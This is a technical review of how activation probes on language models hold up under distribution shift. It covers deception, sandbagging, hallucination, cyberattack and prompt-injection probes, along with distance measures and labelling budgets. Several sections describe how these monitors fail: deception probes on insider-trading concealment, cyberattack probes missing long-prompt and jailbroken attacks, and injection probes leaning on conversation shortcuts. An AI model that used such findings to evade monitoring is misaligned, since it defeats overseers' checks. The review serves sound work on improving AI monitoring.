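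The mean-difference directions for different datasets had cosine similarities between 0.08 and 0.15. The directions for two halves of TruthfulQA, split so that they covered different question categories, had a similarity of about 0.85. Lee and colleagues argue from this that different kinds of hallucination have different directions, and that the low similarities aren't mainly an artefact of format. However, the two halves of TruthfulQA also share a format and a labelling method, so both explanations predict a high similarity between them. A better test would compare the directions for the same kind of hallucination in two formats.

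They also plotted the cosines against the AUROC of direct transfer and found a correlation of 0.86. This is higher than Azizian and colleagues' 0.59, but it comes from only six transfer pairs. Even if the pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.16 to 0.98. The pairs are not independent, because transfer from one dataset to another has the same cosine as transfer back. The six points therefore have only three different cosines, which lie within 0.06 of one another in each model.

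On Mistral, probes adapted with 500 labelled target examples still averaged an AUROC of only 0.703 across the six pairs, compared with 0.931 for probes trained on the target dataset. Their gain over chance (0.5) was less than half that of the target-trained probes, though Lee and colleagues describe the result as rapid recovery.

A smaller pilot is more relevant to probes in use. Lee and colleagues took the mean-difference direction from TruthfulQA's prepared answers and applied it to 817 answers that Qwen had written. The best probe on the prepared answers had an AUROC of 0.943, but the direction had an AUROC of 0.477 on Qwen's answers. The cosine between the directions for prepared and generated answers was −0.095. Changing who wrote the answers was enough to make the direction no better than chance, even on the same benchmark.

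### Failed transfer and missing information

A failed transfer shows that the source probe's direction doesn't work on the target, but the target activations may still contain the information. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) gives an extreme example. Across several models, probes trained on TruthfulQA had AUROCs between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, while a probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. The paper reports that the two directions were essentially orthogonal, with an absolute cosine of 0.08. But an AUROC of 0.18 means the source probe usually ranked the classes in the wrong order, which an unweighted cosine near zero doesn't explain. For balanced classes and normal scores, that AUROC implies a weighted cosine of about −0.54.

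Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for the missing information in the source probe's training data. They trained a logistic regression probe on layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B to detect deception in role-play, and tested it on three other datasets. In Insider Trading Report, a model acting as a trader decides whether to admit that it used inside information. In Insider Trading Confirm, the model has already hidden this and has to say whether it used the information. The third dataset covers sandbagging.

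The source probe had AUROCs of 0.706 on Report, 0.874 on Confirm and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained on the target data scored at least 0.936 on both insider-trading datasets and 0.869 on sandbagging. These probes used only the top 100 principal components of the role-play activations, so those components held enough information to detect deception in all three targets.

Yoo and Skapars then searched for a subset of the 100 components that would make a source-trained probe transfer. Starting with none, they added whichever component most improved AUROC on labelled target examples, and stopped when no addition raised it by more than 0.001. They always trained the probe on role-play data, used the target labels only to choose components, and computed the final scores on target examples that the search had not used. On average, the search selected 15 components for Report, 8 for Confirm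 and 14 for sandbagging.

| Probe | Report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, 19 components that a language model chose | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the target | at least 0.936 | 0.869 |

So training on role-play was good enough, as long as the probe ignored most of the directions in which role-play examples vary. The full probe probably did badly because it gave weight to features that accompany deception in role-play but not elsewhere.

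On Confirm, where the full probe already did fairly well, choosing the same number of components by highest variance worked as well as the search, but on Report and sandbagging it did much worse. Choosing the components with the largest weights in the source probe did no better than using all the activations. Choosing those with the largest weights in a target-trained probe worked well on Report but scored below chance on sandbagging. A component can separate the target classes well and still have the wrong weight in a probe trained on role-play.

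These results don't establish that one small subspace transfers everywhere. When Yoo and Skapars ran the search on each full target dataset, the components for Report and Confirm did not overlap, even though both involve insider trading. Five components appeared in two of the three sets, close to the four or so expected if sets of the same sizes were chosen at random. The search may have found a different workable combination for each target.

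The language model made its choices in the table without target labels. GPT-5-mini read the role-play examples at each end of every component, described the contrast between them, and rated how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components that received the top observed rating, 6 out of 10, in two separate runs. Using only these components closed 78% of the gap between the full probe and the label-based search on Report, but only 25% on sandbagging. The result is promising but comes from one model and one source dataset.

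Scores from a probe trained on the target dataset, like those in the bottom row, show whether a source probe fails because its direction is wrong or because the activations lack the signal. If the target-trained probe also does badly, the activations may lack the signal at that layer and token. But a probe with thousands of weights can also miss a weak signal when trained on only a few hundred labelled questions, and a linear probe cannot find a signal that depends on a curved boundary.

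## How well measured shift has predicted probe failure

If larger shifts hurt a probe's performance more, a researcher could measure the distance between the training questions and some new ones, and estimate the drop in performance before labelling any of the new ones. Case A (a large, harmless shift) and Case D (swapped labels and no measurable shift) contradict this, but they are invented, and real shifts might follow the rule more closely. Many experiments on real shifts change the data in a known way and measure the probe's performance, but not how far the activations moved. Fewer compare a measured distance with the error, and two of those concern power grids and photographs, not language models.

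### ProbeDrift's five training settings

ProbeDrift is the framework behind the 2,000 probes that Stacey and colleagues trained to predict how good a language model's answers are. The test answers stay the same throughout, while the training data, always 1,800 examples, move away from them in five steps:

1. the dataset that the test answers come from
2. a mixture of nine other datasets, covering both question answering and summarisation
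3. one other dataset for the same task
4. several datasets for a different task
5. one dataset for a different task

For the three test sets with short answers (SciQ, TriviaQA and CoQA), the third setting used MedQUAD, a set of medical questions. The fourth used summaries of news articles and chats, and the fifth used only chat summaries.

To score a probe, Stacey and colleagues discard answers one at a time, starting with those the probe trusts least, and track the average quality of the rest. The score is the area under that curve, rescaled so that 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A negative score means that the probe tends to throw out the better answers first. For quality they mainly used AlignScore, a small model that estimates whether an answer agrees factually with a reference. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the three short-answer test sets:

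| Method | Same dataset | Nine other datasets | One dataset, same task | Three datasets, different task | One dataset, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network, middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Small neural network, last layer | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Probe on attention patterns | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Probe on Mahalanobis distances | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.15 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
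| Mahalanobis probe combined with answer probability | 0.58 | 0.59 | −0.14 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Answer probability alone, no training | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Every trained method did much worse at the last step than at the start, but performance did not fall steadily in between. For nine of the eleven trained methods, a dataset for the same task lowered performance more than a single dataset for a different task, even though the same-task dataset comes earlier. The count was the same on Gemma-2-9B.

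Some of this could be noise, since the main results come from one training run per probe. Over five runs of the middle-layer network trained on a different task, the average of three test sets had a standard deviation of 0.05, so the rise from 0.26 to 0.35 could be partly luck. Chance is a less likely explanation for a pattern that recurs across most methods and both models, although several of the methods share components.

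Stacey and colleagues also ordered the steps by judgement rather than by measured distance, and they acknowledge that a new task usually brings a new domain, answer length and difficulty. The order fits some test sets better than others. On TriviaQA, the middle-layer network's scores fell at every step, from 0.74 to 0.48, 0.46, 0.36 and 0.33. On CoQA, they fell from 0.52 to 0.32, then to 0.03 after training on medical questions, before rising to 0.33 and falling to 0.27.

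On short answers, only one trained method beat the answer probability in any shifted setting on either model. This was the combination that scored 0.59 against 0.57, and it uses the answer probability itself. On long answers, the answer probability was no better than chance (−0.01 on Llama). The middle-layer network scored 0.32 on long answers when trained on the same dataset, and between 0.03 and 0.12 otherwise.

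The probe on Mahalanobis distances tests the idea of using distance on single questions. It predicts whether an answer is good using only how far the answer's activations lie from those of some training examples. Even without a shift, it scored 0.30, less than half the score of the best probes.

### The same shift with different graders and probes

Whether a probe counts as having failed can depend on the grader. On PubmedQA, a set of biomedical questions with long answers, the middle-layer network trained on nine other datasets scored 0.04 when AlignScore judged the answers and 0.32 when GPT-5 did. A network trained on PubmedQA itself scored 0.39 and 0.36. Transfer therefore failed almost entirely under AlignScore but lost little under GPT-5. The probe and the activations are the same under both graders, so any distance between the activations is the same too.

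Neither grader is clearly right about long answers. One of the researchers compared 50 pairs of answers from each of three datasets and found that both graders matched human preferences well on short answers but much less well on one-sentence news summaries.

How well a probe generalises also depends on how it is fitted, so the same distance between training and test activations can go with quite different results. Stacey and colleagues fitted linear probes to the same middle-layer activations by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, and by solving for the best weights exactly. After training on a different task, the probes fitted by gradient descent scored 0.26 and those fitted exactly scored 0.05, averaged over Llama and Gemma. The exact solution had probably fitted noise, since 1,800 examples are too few to determine thousands of weights.

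Other design choices make little difference until the data change. Probes that averaged the activations of all the answer's tokens scored 0.58 in the source setting, and probes that used only the last token scored 0.57. When trained on a different task, they scored 0.25 and 0.09.

### Projection plots fitted with labels

To see why probes fail, Stacey and colleagues used partial least squares, which finds the directions along which activations vary together with a label, here the quality of the answer. They fitted two directions to the layer-16 activations of each training set and plotted the same test answers on each pair of axes. Good and bad TriviaQA answers partly separated on axes fitted to TriviaQA, less so on axes fitted to nine other datasets, and hardly at all on axes fitted to summaries.

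They also report the rank correlation between each fitted model's predictions and the quality of the test answers, which puts numbers on the plots:

| Test answers | Axes from the same dataset | Axes from nine other datasets | Axes from summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| TriviaQA | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| PubmedQA | 0.35 | −0.07 | −0.09 |

The correlation on the training data did not predict the correlation on the test answers. For example, the axes from nine other datasets had a correlation of 0.62 on their own training data but −0.07 on the PubmedQA test answers.

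Stacey and colleagues infer from these plots, and from the success of linear probes trained and tested within each dataset, that the information remains after the shift and that the relation between activations and correctness changes. The first claim is well supported. The second needs qualification, because a probe that relies on directions useful only in its training data would fail in the same way, even if another probe would work on both datasets. Yoo and Skapars found this with their role-play probes.

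The plots contain only test answers, so they do not show distance from the training data, and the researcher needs the answers' labels to see whether the colours separate. PubmedQA forms two obvious clusters, but these turned out to be bare yes-or-no answers and answers with an explanation. Telling those two groups apart was not enough for a probe to do well.

### Very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues tested their cyberattack probes under a shift in prompt length, which can be measured by counting tokens. They trained the probes on attack prompts of under 10,000 tokens, then tested them on requests placed within code from several repositories. The harmless prompts in the long-prompt test averaged more than 900,000 tokens. All the probes below used thresholds chosen on validation data without long prompts.

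| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% |
| Linear, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 3.0% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Attention, highest average in a 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Highest-scoring token for each of 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% | 7.6% |
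| Attention, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 3.3% |

Averaging over all tokens explains the 99%. Suppose an attack contains a 1,000-token request that scores 5 per token, surrounded by 900,000 tokens of code that score −2 per token. The average is −1.99, compared with −2.00 for the code alone, so the request barely changes it.

The linear probes in the first two rows are trained the same way, but at test time the second scores a prompt by the highest value of a running average in which each new token counts for half. This catches the long attacks but also flags more than one in eight harmless long prompts. The six probes read the same model's activations on the same prompts, yet on long prompts some miss attacks and others flag harmless ones.

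A distance computed on averaged activations would presumably be large here, since the long prompts are mostly code. It would correctly signal a problem for the probe in the first row, but it would also signal one for the windowed attention probe, which missed only 3% of long attacks. Training on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

The last column shows a different shift, in which Kramár and colleagues applied known jailbreaks, such as adding a misleading suffix, to the short attacks. Averaging over tokens did badly there too. The plain attention probe caught nearly all of these jailbroken attacks, even though it missed 88% of the long ones. So a probe's performance on one kind of shift is weak evidence of its performance on another.

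### Changed instructions and harder questions

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* changed only the text around a statement. One template was the bare statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France." The other put "Is the following correct?" before it and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the probe directions from the two templates were almost perpendicular. Directions from several differently worded instructions were closely aligned, so the presence of an instruction affected the direction far more than its wording did.

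The loss in AUROC depended on the task and the layer. When probes trained on bare statements were tested on versions with a few words of instruction added, those for simple facts lost a lot at particular layers. Those for counting statements ("Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities) lost a lot across the layers, while those for arithmetic lost less.

Adding the instruction to both training and test prompts could improve transfer. At layer 25, probes trained on two-operation sums transferred weakly to simple facts without the instruction, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with it.

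Changing the input to a probe can make the probe less sensitive to rewording. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) replaces each activation with its angles to a fixed set of training examples, called anchors. Models with activations of different sizes then give inputs of the same form, so a probe trained on one model can be used on another. With a shorter prompt template, the AUROC of probes transferred between models changed by about one percentage point, while that of probes trained on the same model fell by more.

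The anchors also helped when the dataset changed but the model did not. A probe trained on MATH, a set of competition problems, had an AUROC of 0.753 on GSM8K with anchors and 0.630 without. On two safety datasets, anchors made almost no difference on average (0.779 against 0.783).

Researchers have also shifted question difficulty on purpose. In the 2023 paper on quirky models, the best method was logistic regression on pairs of prompts that give opposite answers to the same question. When trained on contexts where the model answers truthfully, it recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when the test questions were harder than the training ones. This was encouraging because a probe trained on questions people can check still mostly worked on harder ones.

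*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports less encouraging results. A probe trained to check whether both of two cities are in a country had an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city counting task, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on that task. Probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. Under one of the instructed templates, even a probe trained on three-operation sums scored only 0.59, so there was little signal for any probe to find.

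The paper acknowledges that harder statements in these tasks are also longer. The labels can change with difficulty too, as they did in SciQ. A distance between easy and hard questions would reflect differences in length and labels as well as difficulty.

### New languages, names and corpora

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a more interpretable input makes probes more robust. A sparse autoencoder is a network that converts an activation into a long list of feature values, nearly all zero for any one text. The hope is that each feature stands for a recognisable concept, so that a probe built on a few relevant features would still work when the wording changes.

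One study trained probes on Gemma-2-9B for eight tasks and tested each on 300 shifted examples. Some tests used another language, some altered the spelling of names or swapped historical figures for cartoon characters, and two used extreme versions of standard grammar and inference tasks. Ordinary logistic regression on the activations generally held up better than the probes on features.

A single feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 on English prompts but only 0.64 on prompts translated into French. When Kantamneni and colleagues had the phrase translated into 15 languages, the feature responded most strongly to the English phrase and not at all to the French one. No English test could have revealed this problem, but a histogram of the feature's values on unlabelled French prompts probably would have, because the missing activations would be easy to see.

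In another of their datasets, a tiny shift could greatly reduce probe accuracy. The task was to tell text written by ChatGPT from text written by people, and one feature had an AUROC of 0.82 although it responded mainly to full stops. In this dataset, machine-written texts more often end in a full stop and human ones in a space. Logistic regression on the activations also used punctuation. Trimming the final spaces would hardly change the texts but would presumably remove much of what these probes rely on.

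*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* provides an example of a large shift. Its probes, fitted to seven text-embedding models, graded learner essays from A1 (beginner) to C (advanced). Their agreement with the assigned levels was scored so that 0 is chance, 1 is perfect and larger errors count for more. The score averaged 0.587 when the test essays came from the same nine corpora as the training essays, and 0.379 when the test corpus was absent from training, a drop of more than a third.

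A baseline that used only essay, sentence and word length fell from 0.446 to 0.336. The probes' advantage over it shrank from 0.141 to 0.043, which suggests that most of what they had learned beyond length was specific to the particular corpora.

The mix of labels also differed between corpora. Only two of the 806 Italian essays were above level B1, compared with 76% of those in one English corpus. This mismatch must explain part of the drop, because a probe trained on one mix of levels will predict a similar mix elsewhere. The held-out predictions were indeed spread too evenly over the levels.

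There is weak evidence here that distance matters. In the last layer of one model, the Arabic and Estonian corpora had the lowest scores, and they were the only ones in non-Indo-European languages. But this is one layer of one model, and the two corpora also differ from the rest in their prompts and in how people graded them.

### Measured distances and measured errors

Bakker and Louizos compare a distance with transfer in language models, but only for one pair of datasets. BeaverTails contains curated harmful prompts, and Toxic-chat contains real conversations with a chatbot. The probe predicts whether a safety classifier will label the model's reply unsafe. Toxic-chat examples lie further from their nearest BeaverTails anchor than BeaverTails examples do from their nearest Toxic-chat anchor, and transfer was worse from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat. When the model changed as well, AUROC was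 0.651 in that direction and 0.796 in the other.

Some of that gap arises because Toxic-chat is harder than BeaverTails. Probes trained and tested on the same model and dataset reached 0.875 on Toxic-chat and 0.949 on BeaverTails. The loss from transfer was 0.224 in one direction and 0.153 in the other. The distance still ranks the two directions correctly, but one pair of datasets cannot establish a trend.

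MMD, the Fréchet distance and the proxy A-distance are symmetric, so with a frozen model they give the same value whichever of the two splits the probe is trained on. Transfer can be much better in one direction than the other, and no symmetric distance can predict that difference. The distance to the nearest training example can differ by direction, which is an advantage.

Nadayil Kizhakkethil, Oelhaf and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Cross-Relay Generalization Failure in Machine Learning-Based Power System Protection*, looked for a correlation across 56 transfers. A protection relay monitors voltage and current at one point in a power grid and reacts to faults. They trained a small neural network on simulated measurements from each of eight relays and tested each network at the other seven, keeping the threshold chosen at its own relay.

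On average, false alarms rose from 8.8% to 34.1% and missed faults fell from 39.9% to 31.8%. AUROC fell only from 0.793 to 0.749. The F1 score, which combines missed faults with false alarms, hardly changed (0.730 and 0.734), so anyone testing whether a distance predicts changes in F1 would have had almost no change to predict.

They then computed MMD² between source and target in the network's last hidden layer, separately for windows with and without faults. A researcher without target labels could not do this, so the distance had an advantage. These are its correlations with the errors over the 56 transfers:

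| MMD² between | Error | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows without faults | False alarms | −0.38 | −0.19 |
| Windows with faults | Missed faults | 0.35 | 0.05 |

Larger distances were associated with fewer false alarms, the opposite of what one would expect. The rank correlations are weak, which suggests a few extreme pairs produced much of the linear relationship. Nadayil Kizhakkethil and colleagues conclude that MMD² indicates a shift in the representations but does not explain the failures.

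The test was somewhat unfavourable to MMD. Each of the eight networks has its own hidden layer and kernel bandwidth, so the 56 values are not on one scale, and the correlations come from a single training run. With a frozen language model, each input would at least have the same activations for every source and target. The study is therefore evidence against a rule that larger MMD means more error, but it can't rule out a relationship between MMD and error among the targets of a single probe.

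A classifier did better at a coarser level. The eight relays sit at three junctions, called buses, and a linear classifier on the hidden layer identified the bus with 70.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for always guessing the most common bus. It mostly confused Bus 1 with Bus 3 and separated Bus 2 from both. False alarms followed the same grouping. Networks moved between Bus 1 and Bus 3 had a false-alarm rate of 13.2%. The rate was 67.0% for networks moved from Bus 2 to the other two buses and 36.0% in the reverse direction. The classifier could not have revealed this asymmetry.

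### Nearest neighbours in image models

The largest comparison of predictors comes from image classification. Sorkhei, Matsoukas and colleagues (2025) ran more than 42,000 experiments for *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability*. They took networks trained on one image collection, retrained them on another, and checked how well each of 23 measures ranked the results. Five of the measures were distances between datasets, and a sixth was the average of those five.

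When both the images and the task changed, more distant datasets tended to have higher, not lower, final accuracy. Sorkhei and colleagues suggest that this is because a distance doesn't account for how hard the new task is. Most of the distances did, however, predict well how much the earlier training helped compared with starting from random weights.

The earth mover's distance, the Fréchet distance and a version of MMD did best when the task stayed fixed. In that experiment, the networks always had to recognise the same 345 kinds of object, and only the style of image changed. The three distances ranked the relative gains better than any other published measure.

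For probes, the nearest equivalent of a relative gain is how much worse the probe performs than one trained on the target. A distance may have some chance of ranking that gap, but there is little reason to expect it to rank AUROC, which also depends on how hard the target is.

Sorkhei and colleagues' own proposal beat all 23 measures on average. They split the labelled target images 80/20, classified each image in the smaller part by a vote among its 200 nearest neighbours in the larger part, and used the accuracy as the prediction.

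Nearest-neighbour voting, which needs target labels, estimates how well a probe trained on the target could do. It works for networks that someone will retrain on the target, because it shows whether images of the same class already lie close together. It would mislead someone with a frozen probe. On HaluEval, for example, neighbours would probably vote correctly and so predict success, although the probes trained on TruthfulQA did worse than chance there.

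### Ranking targets, setting a cut-off, or giving a warning

Distance has ranked targets correctly in a few favourable conditions, where the task was held fixed and the outcome was measured as a relative gain or loss. For language-model probes, the evidence comes from only one pair of safety datasets. Ying and colleagues found a much stronger correlation for the weighted cosine (R² = 0.98), but calculating that cosine requires target labels. Johnston and colleagues' measure S tracked performance across models, but a large S means that normal and unusual behaviour are easy to tell apart, so it predicts success rather than failure.

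Anyone who still ranks several targets by distance should at least grade their answers in the same way.

No evidence supports a general cut-off, such as "reject the probe above an A-distance of 1". The linear probes fitted in two ways had the same training and test activations, yet one kept about half of its score and the other about an eighth, so any cut-off would have to be specific to a probe design. Results from other studies are also hard to reuse. Stacey and colleagues surveyed probing papers from 2024 onwards and found that no two had tested the same combination of shifted datasets and that 54% had tried only one type of shift.

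A team that tried to find its own cut-off by transferring a probe between datasets it had already labelled would have too few points, as Lee and colleagues did with six transfers. Five datasets give only ten pairs. Even if those pairs were independent, a correlation of 0.5 between distance and loss would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.19 to 0.86.

The value of a shift warning depends on how often harmless shifts trigger it. In a hypothetical example, a team applies its probe to 20 new datasets and the probe does worse on 12. A domain classifier using thousands of activation entries can separate almost any two datasets, so it might flag all 12 of these and seven of the other eight. The probe would then do worse on 12 of the 19 flagged datasets, or 63%, compared with 60% of all 20.

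A check on the probe's own scores might flag ten of the harmful shifts and two of the harmless ones. A flagged shift would then be harmful 83% of the time, and an unflagged one 25% of the time. Such a check should catch the shifts to French prompts and to long code prompts, because a feature stops firing on the French prompts and nearly every score drops below the threshold on the code prompts. It would miss cases like PubmedQA, where the scores were the same and the probe passed or failed depending on who graded the answers.

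## Checks and remedies when the splits differ

A shift test can flag a harmless change or miss a harmful one, so the easiest way to settle whether the probe generalises is to label a small sample of target questions and score the probe on them.

### Fifty labels or two hundred

The sample should be random. If a team marks only the answers that are quick to check, the sample will probably be easier than the target as a whole.

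Hanley and McNeil's formula estimates the uncertainty of an AUROC A measured on n₁ correct and n₀ incorrect answers:

variance = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁ × n₀)

Here Q₁ = A/(2 − A) approximates the chance that two random correct answers both score above a random incorrect one. Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) approximates the chance that one random correct answer scores above two incorrect ones. The standard error is the square root of the variance. *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, a study of patients with acute respiratory distress, used the formula to check that its existing sample would give a precise enough estimate. For an expected AUROC of 0.75 and groups of 41 and 152 patients, the formula gave a standard error of 0.047.

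With 25 correct and 25 incorrect answers and the same AUROC, the standard error is 0.069. These are the 95% confidence intervals for some possible results:

| Measured AUROC | 50 labels, 25 correct | 50 labels, 45 correct | 200 labels, 100 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.34–0.66 | 0.23–0.77 | 0.42–0.58 |
| 0.75 | 0.61–0.89 | 0.56–0.94 | 0.68–0.82 |
| 0.90 | 0.81–0.99 | 0.80–1.00 | 0.86–0.94 |

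Fifty labels are enough to detect a probe's fall from 0.90 to chance, but even 200 are too few to distinguish 0.75 from 0.80. Narrowing the interval around 0.75 to ±0.02 would take about 2,300 labels. The middle column covers the case where the model is usually right and the sample contains only five errors.

The Hanley–McNeil formula is a good approximation. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* found that it agreed closely with DeLong's method, which uses the actual scores, on forty drug-screening datasets. The two largest disagreements came from datasets with only 8 and 16 positive examples. For small samples, *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies* (2022) found that DeLong's method on a logit scale gave accurate intervals with about 60 examples. Related questions are a bigger concern. *Artificial Intelligence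 for Breast MRI Lesion Classification* notes that the Hanley–McNeil formula can understate uncertainty when several lesions come from one patient, and several questions about one scenario would cause the same problem.

The team should also compute accuracy at the existing threshold, because a probe can still rank examples well when that threshold no longer classifies them well. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* gives the standard error of a proportion, such as an accuracy p on n questions, as √(p(1 − p)/n). An accuracy of 80% has a 95% margin of error of about 11 percentage points with 50 labelled questions and 5.5 with 200.

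### A probe trained on the target

If AUROC on the labelled sample is poor, the next step is to train a probe on the target data to see whether the activations lack the information or the source probe has the wrong direction.

*Decision Boundaries Matter* (2026), a study of fake-image detectors, gives a procedure that would also work on a language model's activations:

1. Split the labelled target examples 80/20.
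2. On the larger part, standardise the features and choose the regularisation strength from five values between 0.01 and 100 by five-fold cross-validation.
3. Refit on the whole of the larger part.
4. Score the result once on the smaller part.

This probe averaged an AUROC of 0.980 across 14 target domains, so the frozen features still separated real images from fake ones. The paper uses this score as a diagnostic reference because a method without target labels may not reach it.

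With 200 labels, holding out a fifth would leave 40 questions for the final score, and an AUROC of 0.75 would have an interval of about 0.60 to 0.90. Rotating the held-out fifth and averaging the five scores is better. The source probe has not trained on any of these questions, so the team can score it on all 200.

Probes on language models often perform well when trained on the target domain but transfer poorly from other domains. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) trained probes for six models on financial, medical and transport questions. Within each domain, AUROC was near-perfect from the early middle layers onwards, but for transfer to or from transport it was only 0.52–0.74.

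Probing the wrong layer could produce the same pattern, so the comparison should include a source probe retrained at the target's best layer. Kumar (2026) ran this check in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* on two Gemma 3 models, using three datasets of deceptive answers. Moving to the target's best layer lowered the average transfer AUROC by 0.048 for the 12B model and 0.028 for the 27B model, which suggests that layer choice was not the main problem. The size of the effect is uncertain because Kumar gives the 27B average before the change as 0.602, but the six transfer scores in the main results average 0.418.

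If a probe trained on the target distribution does poorly, the signal may be missing, or the labels may be bad or too few. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* trained probes on Wikipedia text and tested them on C4, a noisier collection of web text. On Mistral 7B, the Wikipedia probe's partial correlation with the quantity it was trained to predict was 0.155 on C4, half its value on Wikipedia text. A probe trained on C4 itself scored −0.010. The paper attributes this low score to noisy training labels, and the Wikipedia probe's success on C4 shows that the signal was there.

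A learning curve helps show whether more labels would improve the result. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe for ten emotions classified 58.7% of held-out examples correctly after training on 80 examples per emotion, and 61.6%, 63.2% and 63.6% after 160, 240 and 320, so the curve had nearly flattened by the end. If one class is rare, the team may need fewer examples of it than expected. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) found that very few positives could be enough when negatives were plentiful, but its task was spam detection, which is easy for current models.

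### Baselines that read only the text

A probe can score well on labelled target questions by relying on surface features that will not predict the labels elsewhere. Classifiers that do not use the activations help test for this.

An activation is a fixed function of the prompt. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) uses this to prove that an activation adds no information about the label once the whole prompt is known. A probe may still have an advantage because it can extract the information with a simple classifier and few labels. The size of that advantage depends on the alternatives.

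Tsatsos describes text-only baselines that need little compute. The classifier turns each prompt into word counts, with less weight on words that occur in most prompts (TF-IDF), and fits the same kind of logistic regression as the probe. Tsatsos tried single words, single words plus adjacent pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and the number of characters alone, and the character sequences did best. A frozen sentence-embedding model followed by logistic regression makes a stronger baseline.

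Probes sometimes beat a word-count baseline by only a small margin. For the ten emotions, word counts gave 54.6% accuracy and the best probe 63.6%, while a probe trained on shuffled labels scored 10.6%, about the level of guessing. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word counts detected toxic text with an AUROC of 0.903, and probes transferred between models reached 0.926 and 0.952. The baseline fell to 0.836 with only 500 labels, so a fair comparison gives both methods the same number of labels.

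Baselines may also do much worse when the data change. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained on synthetic conversations, and its word-based classifier did significantly worse than an attention probe on separate evaluation datasets. The team should score its baselines on target questions too, and preferably on some questions where surface cues point to the wrong label.

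### Misleading wording

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote such questions for *Structured but Silent*. Before the model replies, their probes predict whether a user's request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it would change something, for example by making a booking. The probes are scored as correct on a request only if all three predictions are right.

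Choo and colleagues trained probes on 1,600 requests and tested them on 920 others, of which 400 came from five subject areas missing from the scenario-based training data. Across four models, the probes got between 92.5% and 94.8% right. They then tested the probes on 220 requests with misleading wording. One request gives the number of cables listed in a report titled "Current Stock" and asks for that number. The title suggests looking up live stock, but the answer is already in the request.

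| Method | Ordinary test requests | Misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% | 60.5% |
| Words and word pairs | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Words and character sequences | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.1% | 37.3% |

The probe's lead over the best baseline grew from 8 points to 22, so it evidently uses something beyond these surface features. It still lost a third of its accuracy, which the results on new subject areas had not suggested would happen. The loss was mostly in two of the three predictions. The probe still predicted whether a request would change something with 97.3% accuracy when the wording was misleading on that point. Choo and colleagues define that label by the verbs in the request, which may make it hard to disguise.

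These 220 requests are a stress test, so accuracy on them does not estimate accuracy in ordinary use. GPT-5 wrote them, and another language model screened them. The study used them only for testing, so it does not show whether a probe trained on similar requests would do better.

### Clean twins

Probes can also rely on shortcuts other than wording. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studied probes for indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as an email or a file. The probes use the agent's activations after each item to flag suspected attacks for a slower check.

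The usual evaluation uses conversations that contain an attack, and labels the moments just after the agent reads the attack as positives and all other moments as negatives. On six models, probes trained this way had AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00. But a logistic regression on seven numbers, four for position in the conversation and three for text lengths, had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 in the applications it had trained on.

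Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attack with its clean twin, the same point in the same task without the attack. The standard probe's median AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.87. At the default threshold, the probe flagged 80% of the clean twins and 98% of harmless notices written in the attack's formatting. The seven-number baseline fell to 0.65–0.75, so the probe had learned something about the attack as well as the shortcut.

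Held-out conversations from the same benchmark could not reveal this, because attacks came at predictable points in those conversations too. Comparing the embeddings of the two sets would presumably have shown no difference. For a correctness probe, the equivalent of a clean twin would be a second question with the same template, topic and length, chosen so that the model gets one of the two right and the other wrong.

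### Resetting the threshold

If AUROC on the target is good but accuracy is poor, the probe still ranks examples well and the team only needs a new threshold. A new threshold corrects for a shift that moves both classes along the probe direction, or for a change in the mix of labels.

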